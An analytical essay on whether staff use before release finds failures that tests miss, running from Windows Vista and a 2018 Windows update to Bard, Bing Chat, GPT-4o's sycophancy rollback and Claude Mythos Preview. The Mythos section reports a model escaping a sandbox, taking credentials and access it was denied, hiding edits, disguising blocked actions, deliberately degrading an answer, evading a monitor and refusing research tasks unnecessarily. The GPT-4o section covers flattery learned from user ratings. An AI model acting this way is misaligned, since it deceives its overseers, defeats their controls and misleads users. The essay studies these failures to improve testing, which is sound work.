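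Brian Valentine, who had set up Microsoft's "dogfood" server years earlier, led the recovery with Amitabh Srivastava, a computer scientist new to Windows. Srivastava's team had drawn a map, 8 feet tall and 11 feet wide, of how the parts of Windows depended on each other. Guth compares it to a haphazard train map. By late October his team was automating tests that people had done by hand. The system kept features with too many bugs out of Longhorn. A programmer with too many outstanding bugs went to "bug jail" and could not write new code until the bugs were fixed.

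These rules partly replaced the work Cutler had done in person on NT. Gates worried that they would burden engineers and leave them no time to invent anything, and some programmers objected. Srivastava asked Cutler for help. On 1 December, Cutler told 1,000 engineers that he had used the tools to write nearly bug-free code, which persuaded some of them.

Four days before Christmas, the Windows group installed a workable version on their own PCs, less than four months after the reset. According to Guth, the time to create a new build had fallen to "just a few days". He probably means a combined version that worked, because assembling the code took much less time. In *Programming Windows*, Lucovsky describes how the team assembled more than 50 million lines of code almost every day, in a process that took 12 to 13 hours.

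Microsoft sent the first test version to 500,000 customers in July 2005. The team expected tens of thousands of problem reports and received a couple of thousand. The low count may reflect missing features as well as a large improvement. *Programming Windows* quotes a Microsoft presenter who admitted at a demonstration that this version lacked most of the features ordinary users would see.

Self-hosting did recover. Shortly before the public tests of 2006, a Microsoft employee wrote on a company blog that he had been running Vista on his main work PC for more than a month. He regularly installed the daily builds and found they were getting better. We can't say how much staff use helped, because Microsoft had also dropped features, started from cleaner code and added automatic checks.

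### What staff could not have found in Vista

Vista came out in late 2006 and early 2007. Darrow (2017) recalls in *End of an Era* that customers complained it was slow to load and ran badly on computers sold as "Vista-capable". Most of these complaints provide little evidence about self-hosting, though they often appear in accounts of Vista's failure.

Drivers, the software that lets Windows work with hardware such as graphics cards, are one example. The hardware's maker usually writes them. Vista moved drivers out of the core of the system so that a faulty one would be less likely to crash the computer, and manufacturers had to rewrite a great deal of code as a result. Crowley says that Microsoft had delayed Vista so often that manufacturers found it hard to schedule the work, and many drivers were missing or unreliable at launch. More staff use might have revealed some of these gaps, but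 the manufacturers would still have had to write the drivers.

Staff also could not have tried all of the hardware. According to Microsoft, Windows ran on 16 million combinations of hardware and drivers by 2018. If 5,000 employees had each tried 20 combinations, with no overlap, they would have covered 100,000, or less than 1% of the total.

The same applies to customers' programs, which had already caused trouble late in the NT project. Microsoft counted 35 million Windows applications in 2018. Many are specialised or old, and few employees would open something like a dentist's ten-year-old billing program.

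Vista's poor performance on slower machines may have been only partly a failure of self-hosting. Windows XP originally required 64 megabytes of memory, while Vista required 512 and needed about a gigabyte to run well. Staff with powerful PCs might not have noticed the problem. But Crowley thinks that the team was also too rushed to improve performance, and that Microsoft had planned Vista for faster hardware that never arrived. If employees had used cheap laptops, they would have found the problem earlier, but the team would have had no more time to fix it.

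### Other explanations for Longhorn's failure

A smaller project might have survived the same build system. Longhorn was meant to include new systems for file storage, graphics and communication between programs, much of it written in a programming language that Microsoft had only recently developed. Crowley thinks this plan was a mistake from the start, and points out that when Microsoft removed these components three years into the project, the team was effectively starting from scratch. IT Brew (2025) reports that Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive during the project, later called the path from Longhorn to Vista his biggest regret and told ZDNet that it had tied up a big team on something that proved less valuable.

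Staff also had other work. Attacks on Windows XP forced Allchin to move some of his best engineers to fixing security flaws, and other engineers were adapting Windows to a new generation of processors.

Management was another problem. InternetNews' *Microsoft Developer Unloads On The Vista Process* summarises a long complaint that Philip Su, who had spent five years as a Windows programmer, published on a Microsoft website before Vista's release. Su counted 11 layers of management between Gates and an ordinary developer. He mainly blamed the slow progress on a history of "belittlement and aggression", which made people afraid to tell their superiors that they would miss a deadline. Microsoft replied that his was one view among many and that there was also much optimism about Vista.

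If Su was right, more self-hosting would have helped less than it did on NT. A vice president whose PC crashes can see that the product isn't ready, but managers learn most of what they know from subordinates, and here the subordinates had reasons to lie.

These explanations are compatible, because an overambitious plan produces more unfinished code, which makes the combined build less stable and harder for staff to use. A shortage of testers is an unlikely cause, since Windows Server 2003, the last major release before the reset, had 2,400 testers and 2,000 developers.

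### The update that deleted files

On 2 October 2018, fourteen years after the reset, Microsoft released a Windows 10 update that deleted some customers' files. The company paused the rollout within days.

Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains the cause. Windows lets users move standard folders such as Documents to a new location. Someone whose C drive is full might tell Windows to use a Documents folder on a D drive instead, but leave old tax records in the original folder. After an earlier update, users who had moved folders complained about empty duplicate folders, so Microsoft wrote code to remove them. Because of another change in how Microsoft put the update together, this code also deleted old folders that still had files in them. In this example, the user would lose the tax records but keep the files on the D drive.

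Microsoft said users had reported actual data loss in one in 10,000 installations. At that rate, a group of 5,000 employees who all installed the update would have had about a 39% chance of including anyone who lost files.

That calculation assumes that employees updated the way customers did, and they probably did not. Customers went directly from the April 2018 version to the October one. Microsoft's engineers installed new builds daily, so most were moving from one recent build to the next. Windows Central's *Microsoft prepares 'rerelease' of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* argues that outside volunteers were less likely to see the fault if they updated from build to build, and the same should be true of staff.

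### Why Microsoft missed the volunteers' reports

Some volunteers in the Windows Insider programme, who try unfinished versions of Windows, had reported the deletions months before the release, according to BetaNews' *Windows Insiders reported the Windows 10 file deletion problem to Microsoft*. Softpedia found that a second fault in the same update, which could also destroy data, had been reported too.

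The reports went to Microsoft's Feedback Hub, where users could vote for a problem that someone else had already described. Voting works well for common annoyances. If 50,000 people dislike a new menu, many of them will find the same complaint and vote for it. But someone who has lost their photographs may write a new report without searching for similar ones. Microsoft had a feature that was supposed to group such reports and add up their votes. MacSurfer's *Windows 10 1809 bungle* quotes Rafael Rivera, who follows Microsoft closely and found "tons of reports" of data loss that the feature had failed to group. Each had few votes, so they got lost among thousands of minor complaints.

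BetaNews suggests that Microsoft's testers may instead have been unable to reproduce the problem. Microsoft's response fits Rivera's explanation better. A week after the release, it let people rate the severity of a problem when they reported it, and said this should help it notice serious faults that few people report.

Microsoft also released the update to the public without first giving it to a group of volunteers called Release Preview, according to Windows Central. These volunteers normally received the finished version of a major update before the public did, and updated from the previous public version as customers would. Release Preview might have produced more reports, though Microsoft could have missed those too.

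This is evidence that people using a product before release can find a serious fault that the developer's tests missed. But these people were outside volunteers, so it isn't evidence that staff use does the same. It also shows that a report from only a few people does little good if the developer ranks reports by how many people make them.

### Whether cutting testers was to blame

In July 2014, Fortune cited a report that Microsoft's coming job cuts might include software testers. Before the cuts, Microsoft had roughly one tester per developer, according to Business Insider's *One of Satya Nadella's key changes at Microsoft could be backfiring*, and many of those laid off worked in testing. Microsoft made developers responsible for basic testing and relied more on data from users' machines.

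This may have contributed to the 2018 fault. A professional tester might have tried the update on a PC with two Documents folders, or read the reports that had few votes. In a second essay for HackerNoon, Crowley criticises Microsoft for eliminating much of its testing organisation before it had a replacement. He thinks it mattered more that the Windows team still let programmers merge unfinished features with known defects and fix them later, while Office required a stable, usable build at all times. Crowley helped to lead Office's change to that practice, so he has some reason to favour it. He also warns against judging an entire process by a few well-known bugs.

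BetaNews blames the pace of two major updates a year. Windows Central reports that many people at Microsoft disagreed, because that pace let them release finished features sooner.

Microsoft argued that quality was improving overall, citing a steady three-year fall in calls and chats to customer service even as more machines ran Windows 10. Quality may well have improved, but a fault that affects one customer in 10,000 barely changes the number of calls and chats, even when it destroys the customer's files.

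### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft gave the repaired update to volunteers first, including those in Release Preview, and released it again on 13 November 2018. It offered the update to customers more slowly than it had in April, according to its re-release notice.

In March 2019, Microsoft said a new build first had to pass automated and manual tests (Microsoft 2019). The company then looked at data and feedback from its own engineers' machines before considering a wider release. Staff use was still an important step, but Microsoft did not rely on it to represent customers.

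Microsoft kept the next major update in Release Preview for longer, as a soak period. Volunteers had it from early April 2019, and Microsoft began offering it to the public on 21 May, according to Microsoft's *How to get the Windows 10 May 2019 Update* (2019). Of all the changes, this one addressed the file-deletion fault most directly, because these volunteers were updating from the same version as customers.

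## Testers' doubts overruled: from the first chatbots to the GPT-4o rollback, 2023 to 2025

Microsoft overlooked the volunteers' reports of deleted files in 2018 because each report had so few votes. In early 2023, Google employees complained internally about Bard, the company's first public chatbot, and nearly 7,000 people saw one of the complaints, so Google could hardly have missed them.

### Bard and Bing Chat in 2023

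Google asked about 80,000 employees to test Bard before releasing it in March 2023, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, quotes one employee who called Bard "a pathological liar". Another asked how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have led to a crash. In February, someone wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Many who read the message agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

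Members of Google's responsible innovation team also judged that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, overruled their risk evaluation in March, according to people familiar with the matter. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited "experimental" launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees thought the safety checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors.

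Bard's formal review and the employees who tested it agreed, so this is not a case of staff finding what evaluation missed. The employees were also testing Bard at the company's request and did not depend on it for their work. Google's leaders, who had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, already had plenty of warnings.

Microsoft had a different problem with Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, which it opened to a limited group of outside testers in February 2023. In long conversations, the chatbot could become hostile or infatuated. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that it compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him. According to SupplyChainBrain, Microsoft had prepared for wrong answers and for people who tried to provoke racist or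 harmful replies, but not for open-ended personal conversations. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told NPR that Microsoft "didn't quite predict" this use. NPR's broadcast on WFAE (2023) adds that the developers had not held hours-long personal conversations with the chatbot.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* says the trouble came in sessions of 15 or more questions. In the same week, 71% of testers' ratings of the chatbot's answers were a thumbs-up. Ratings could be high despite the trouble because long sessions were rare. In a later post, also called *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It limited each session to five questions and their replies.

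Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 about insults from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing an earlier version under that name in India since late 2020. Mollman could not verify the user's transcript, though it closely resembles what Roose and others saw.

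The support representative who answered the complaint did not understand it, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of web services, said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. An outside trial had probably exposed the fault months earlier, but the people who could fix it didn't know. Microsoft might well also have found the fault by asking a few employees to spend two hours talking to the chatbot about their lives.

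### How OpenAI reviewed its GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about this period for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, and a version known internally as HH won.

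OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own account of the failure, describes four kinds of review.

| Review | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, using fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Expert "vibe checks" | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
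| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No reported failure |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences between replies, and usage among a small group of users | Users liked it |

OpenAI does not give separate results for the safety evaluations, but the update must have passed them, because OpenAI went on to start an A/B test. The evaluations mainly covered people using the model to do harm, and in this case the model could harm the person using it.

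In the vibe checks, experienced model designers talked with the new model to look for problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. The designers knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

None of the four reviews specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users by flattering or agreeing with them. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that work part of its release process. It already instructed its models to avoid sycophancy in the Model Spec, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. So this was a known failure, and OpenAI could have tested for it.

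### How thumbs-up ratings probably encouraged flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals might measure whether a reply is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The relative weight given to each signal affects what the model learns.

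The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has not published its formula, but a simplified version with two signals would be

R = (1 − w) × P + w × U

where P is the score from the primary signal, U is the score from user ratings, w is the weight on those ratings, and R is the total reward.

In an invented example, someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have no weight, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.6. If they make up 30% of the total, the honest reply gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training starts to favour flattery even though the honest reply still scores higher on the primary signal.

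In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes in the GPT-4o update together weakened the primary signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings probably added to the effect, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it. He argues that when there are several rewards, training tends to improve whichever is easiest to raise, and flattery is much easier to learn than giving better advice.

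The user ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was widespread. OpenAI says each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. Windows had similar faults, which appeared only when two teams combined their work.

### From rollout to rollback

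OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying example, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth".

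OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and reading feedback. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The next day, it said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

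The previous version, a March update called GG, had the same fault to a lesser degree. Altman said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the update's gains in maths, science and coding.

This complicates the case for expert testers. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mentions any warning from testers about GG. The testers may have noticed the large change in HH after missing a smaller one in March. A/B tests have a similar weakness because they compare a new version with the current one, which may already be too flattering.

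### What the testers noticed

OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some expert testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. The company says it had to weigh some experts' vague feeling against good results from its evaluations and A/B tests. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

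Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The two accounts do not quite contradict each other, because staff could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a finding of the formal test. OpenAI also admits that it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Both sides have a motive to shade their accounts, since a vague warning makes the company look better and a clear one favours the team that raised it. I think the employees are more likely to be right about what the team noticed, because several of them gave the same account and it describes specific behaviour. We know less about how much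 of this reached the people who approved the release.

The experts noticed signs of a problem that the automated evaluations had not shown. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts. But the experts were talking to the model in order to judge it, so the case does not show that employees find such failures in their ordinary work. It is better evidence for giving skilled people time to explore a model without a script.

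### Why the A/B test made the update look better

The A/B test involved real users asking their own questions, which is closer to normal use than anything OpenAI's staff did. These users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Real use therefore does not always detect failures better than a planned test.

The test was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because flattery could improve the results it measured. A user who is told that their novel is brilliant may well click thumbs-up and return the next day. They would recognise the fault only if they knew the novel was mediocre, and even then they might enjoy the compliment.

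The A/B test was also not independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, and it used those ratings, among other measures, to judge A/B tests. A good result showed that the training had worked, but was little evidence that the company had trained for the right thing.

After release, users could describe what bothered them and compare replies in public, so those who had received extravagant praise could see that others were getting it too. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users". Most people may still have liked the update, in which case the A/B test measured their preferences correctly and OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from the result.

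### Why staff are unlike the public

OpenAI says one of its main lessons was that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". The company had seen less of this a year earlier, and its review had not focused on it. An employee who wants help with a program may find flattery slightly irritating and can run the program to see whether it works, but someone asking whether to leave a marriage or stop taking medication can't test the answer that way.

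Lambert says that many of the people who build these models write clever prompts or use versions chosen for top performance, so their experience differs from an average user's. The Microsoft developers who had never held a long personal conversation with Bing Chat were similarly unfamiliar with how some users would experience it.

A company's staff may also be too few to reveal rare problems. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is equivalent to 560,000 people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. At the same rate, a company with 5,000 employees would have only three or four. Those employees might also avoid discussing their delusions or marriages on a work account that colleagues could monitor.

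People had used OpenAI's technology for personal advice before, however. In 2020 OpenAI staff examined Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create AI companions, and found users who relied on it to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how OpenAI's technology handled such subjects and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

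OpenAI also had more recent warnings. In a study it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use it more. But it gave OpenAI a reason not to assume that an update was better just because people returned to ChatGPT more often. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders also received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to investigate.

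Staff can find a failure like this without having the public's problems themselves, but they have to look for it. Krueger did so by asking questions a vulnerable user might ask.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would give spot checks more weight, improve its evaluations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

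The clearest evidence of change is in the evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that a sycophancy score based on conversations resembling real use fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some improvement on the test was to be expected. Early A/B tests give better evidence because they used real traffic. In those tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

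OpenAI admitted in the same document that emotional dependency was still hard to measure. In October 2025, it added evaluations of emotional reliance and mental health, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It said the work had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by September 2026 the company required models of that class to pass alignment evaluations before its own staff could use them as coding agents, at first with restrictions. But OpenAI introduced these rules because of Astra's hacking abilities and an earlier security incident, so they are weak evidence that it kept its promises about ChatGPT's personality.

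There is much less evidence on whether testers' doubts now count for more. The system cards give scores, which don't show how managers respond when an expert disagrees with them. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

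### When a vague doubt should stop a release

OpenAI's decision looks worse now than it did at the time. Lambert says that models often feel strange and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong. Many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor because it behaved oddly, but he considers its problems minor. He estimates that OpenAI had around a hundred or more signals to check before a release. A company that held back every model that made someone uneasy would also hold back many improvements. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, similarly said of Bing Chat that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to a faster competitor.

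An invented example shows how serious this objection is. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and 36 of the 90 good ones. Only 8 of the 44 updates that worry them, or 18%, are faulty. Blocking all 44 would delay 4.5 good updates for every faulty one it stopped. That is worthwhile only if releasing a faulty update does more than 4.5 times as much damage as delaying a good one.

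Suppose instead that the company blocks an update only when testers can name the behaviour and reproduce it, which they can do for 6 of the bad updates and 5 of the good ones. Then 6 of the 11 blocked updates, or 55%, are bad. The company misses two more bad updates but delays far fewer good ones.

So vague unease should usually lead to a short delay and an investigation. In April 2025, testers could have written 200 prompts describing bad plans and collected replies from HH, GG and an older version. People who didn't know which version wrote each reply could then have counted the replies that praised the plan. Including the older version would have helped show whether GG was already too flattering. This might have taken a few days, about as long as the faulty update was in use.

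A report deserves more weight when several testers reach the same conclusion before talking to each other, and when the behaviour breaks a rule the company has already written down. It would also help to record each tester's doubts and whether problems followed. If a tester's unease preceded real problems in six updates out of eight, for example, managers would have a reason to take even that tester's vague complaints seriously.

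Managers should also ask whether their good results would have looked any different if the testers were right. OpenAI's probably would not have, because the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and a more flattering model could be expected to do well in an A/B test that rewarded pleasing people. The good scores were evidence that the update was popular and capable, but they gave almost no reason to dismiss a complaint that it was too eager to please.

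## Failures that appeared only in staff use: Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

The best published evidence that staff use can find failures that tests miss comes from Anthropic. In early 2026, its employees ran into failures in Claude Mythos Preview while doing their own work, after planned tests had cleared the model for staff use. OpenAI's testers, by contrast, noticed GPT-4o's flattery because they were talking to the model to evaluate it.

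Claude Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing software and at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public because of its hacking skills. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and offered it to a few organisations for defensive security work. Nearly everything we know about the six weeks in between comes from two documents that Anthropic published that day. The *System Card* (2026) describes the tests and incidents, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the danger that the model might act against its developer's intentions.

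### The 24-hour check

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that, for 24 hours, the company kept the first usable snapshot out of Claude Code and its other agentic tools, where a model can change files and run programs on the company's own systems. Only a small group had access, while staff who worked on alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments.

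One assessment was an automated behavioural audit, in which another model plays the user and invents situations where the new model might misbehave, to see whether it does. The team also tested the model after suppressing the internal signs that it recognised a test. Other assessments measured whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. Security specialists tried to get it to steal the company's most important cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

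For the assessment closest to staff use, the team replayed a week of employees' real coding-agent prompts on the new model and reviewed the results with offline monitoring. But employees had written those prompts for older models. Someone who trusted Opus 4.6 with only half an hour's work would have asked for no more than that. Anthropic says that once staff had Mythos Preview, they used it quite broadly, often with more access and less supervision than they had given earlier models. The replay could not include those later requests.

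The check found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about malicious instructions in its system prompt. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong. The team recommended giving staff the model, and they got it after research leaders had reviewed the findings.

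Anthropic later admitted that the check did not catch the most concerning behaviours, which "emerged only through subsequent monitored internal use". It also says it did not know how much risk these early versions posed when it first gave them to staff. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the new check an important detail that others had overlooked and notes the same admission.

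### What went wrong, and where

Anthropic saw "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. The system card describes only some of the incidents, and not all of those it describes came from employees' ordinary work.

Two failures clearly arose in staff use. In one, an employee asked for help preparing some code-related material, and the model leaked internal information by posting the material on a public website, which the employee had not wanted. In the other, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model shut down all similar evaluations, which were expensive and included those that colleagues were running. Nobody in either case was trying to make the model misbehave.

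In a larger group of incidents, earlier versions looked for credentials that nobody had given them, and in several cases reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. The system card doesn't list where each of these happened. But offline monitoring found the same behaviour in staff sessions, typically when an employee had started the model without the access the task needed, so at least some of these incidents probably came from ordinary work.

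The system card places the cases of concealment in "internal testing", which could mean tests or staff use, so their origin is less clear. In one, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method and reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. In another, it hid changes to files that it had no permission to edit. In a third, the model tried to disguise an action that Claude Code had blocked, until a further check stopped the attempt. The Claude Code case sounds like staff use, but the estimation problem sounds more like a test.

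The most dramatic incident occurred in a planned behavioural test rather than in staff use, although staff were already using that version of the model by then. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computer, and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model escaped and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

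The two clear cases largely meet the standard for evidence from the first section. Some outside partners also had early versions, but their small trials produced no reports of serious incidents, so staff were not learning from these partners where to look for failures. The weak point is that Anthropic does not say which version was involved in each incident. The 24-hour check covered the first version that staff used, so a few of the failures may have been new in a later version rather than missed in the first.

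The evidence also comes entirely from Anthropic. I think the company's admission that its new safety check missed the worst problems is credible, because it is embarrassing. But outsiders learned about the incidents only when Anthropic chose to publish them. A critical post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company's own safety policy probably obliged it to report sooner. The policy appeared to require a published discussion of risk within 30 days for some internal deployments, which would have made the deadline 26 March.

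### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic gives several reasons why testing missed these failures. Very long sessions are hard to simulate because the automated tester has to invent everything the model sees, and the files, error messages and colleagues' replies must still be consistent with each other after 200 steps. Many of the worst behaviours are also rare, so testers need to run many sessions to see one. Limiting access to a small group made the check safer but exposed the model to less varied use than it had across the whole company. The team also had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

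The effect of rarity is easy to calculate. If a failure happens with probability p in each session, the chance of getting through n sessions without seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of sessions, the chance that testers miss it in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need that figure to fall to 0.05. When p is small, this takes about 3/p sessions, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions takes about 30,000 sessions to find, and one that happens once in a million takes about 3 million. To run 3 million sessions in 24 hours, Anthropic would have had to complete about 35 every second.

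The system card's full behavioural audit, which is larger than most such tests, used about 2,300 sessions per model. If those sessions had been typical of real work, they would have had about a 21% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, and a 0.2% chance of including one that occurs once in a million.

Tests differ from real work, however, which can make failures easier or harder to find. A good scenario makes the model more likely to fail. If it raises the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, 300 sessions are enough. But if the test leaves out whatever causes the failure, such as four hours of accumulated obstacles, the rate may be close to zero, so even a million runs might not find it.

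Rarity also can't fully explain why testing missed these failures, because related behaviour was fairly common in training. Anthropic used another model to summarise several hundred thousand training episodes. In about 0.2% of them, the new model gave itself more access after being blocked. At that rate, 1,500 episodes are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model also tried to get past network restrictions to download data and take a shortcut through the task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes.

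Anthropic had noticed some of this behaviour before staff got the model, and it had raised some concern. But it was unclear whether the behaviour would carry over to real work, because in training a shortcut could simply be a way of getting a higher score. These percentages cover much of the training process, and Anthropic does not say how many cases it had seen by 24 February. Still, part of the problem was deciding what the evidence meant, and more test sessions might not have settled that.

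Another possible explanation is that the model behaved better because it recognised the tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports Anthropic's finding that the model privately suspected it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural test sessions. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of that suspicion, the model became somewhat more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This suspicion was therefore probably not the main reason the tests missed the failures. The evidence is incomplete, though, because researchers did not repeat the experiment in their most realistic coding tests.

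Staff use largely avoids this problem because the work is real. A model can still mistake real work for a test, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did, so Anthropic exaggerates slightly when it calls data from staff use "inherently immune" to the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that employees give a model fewer strange or hostile tasks than testers do.

### What staff noticed and what monitoring found

It matters whether employees noticed these failures themselves or offline monitoring found them later in the employees' sessions. An Anthropic employee who leaves a model working during a meeting may never see the step where it went wrong, whereas an NT programmer whose PC crashed knew immediately.

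Employees mostly reported problems that interfered with their work. The clearest theme in reports about the final version was that the model kept working on a task when it should have stopped and waited for a person. Reports about earlier versions mentioned dense, jargon-filled writing, unnecessary refusals of research tasks, and replies to requests that nobody had made. Some employees also thought the model spent too much effort on notes to itself as it approached the limit of the text it could hold in memory. Employees liked the model overall, and some praised it for checking other agents' work instead of accepting wrong conclusions.

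These reports show what annoyed people, but not how often anything happened. Surveying staff formally may not help much. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's survey of employees about Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small.

Offline monitoring found things that employees were less likely to see. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 read what models wrote in staff sessions, including their reasoning. One monitor covered the output of all sessions in the most common agentic tools wherever the model had written out its reasoning. Another also covered the employees' prompts, for about a quarter of the exchanges in which the model took an action. The table shows the limits that Anthropic gives for four kinds of behaviour. A completion is a single response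 from the model, and a long session contains many. The last column applies the 3/p rule.

| Behaviour in staff sessions | Share of completions | Completions needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction | Under 0.01% | More than 30,000 |
| Starting other agents with more freedom than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% | More than 30,000 |
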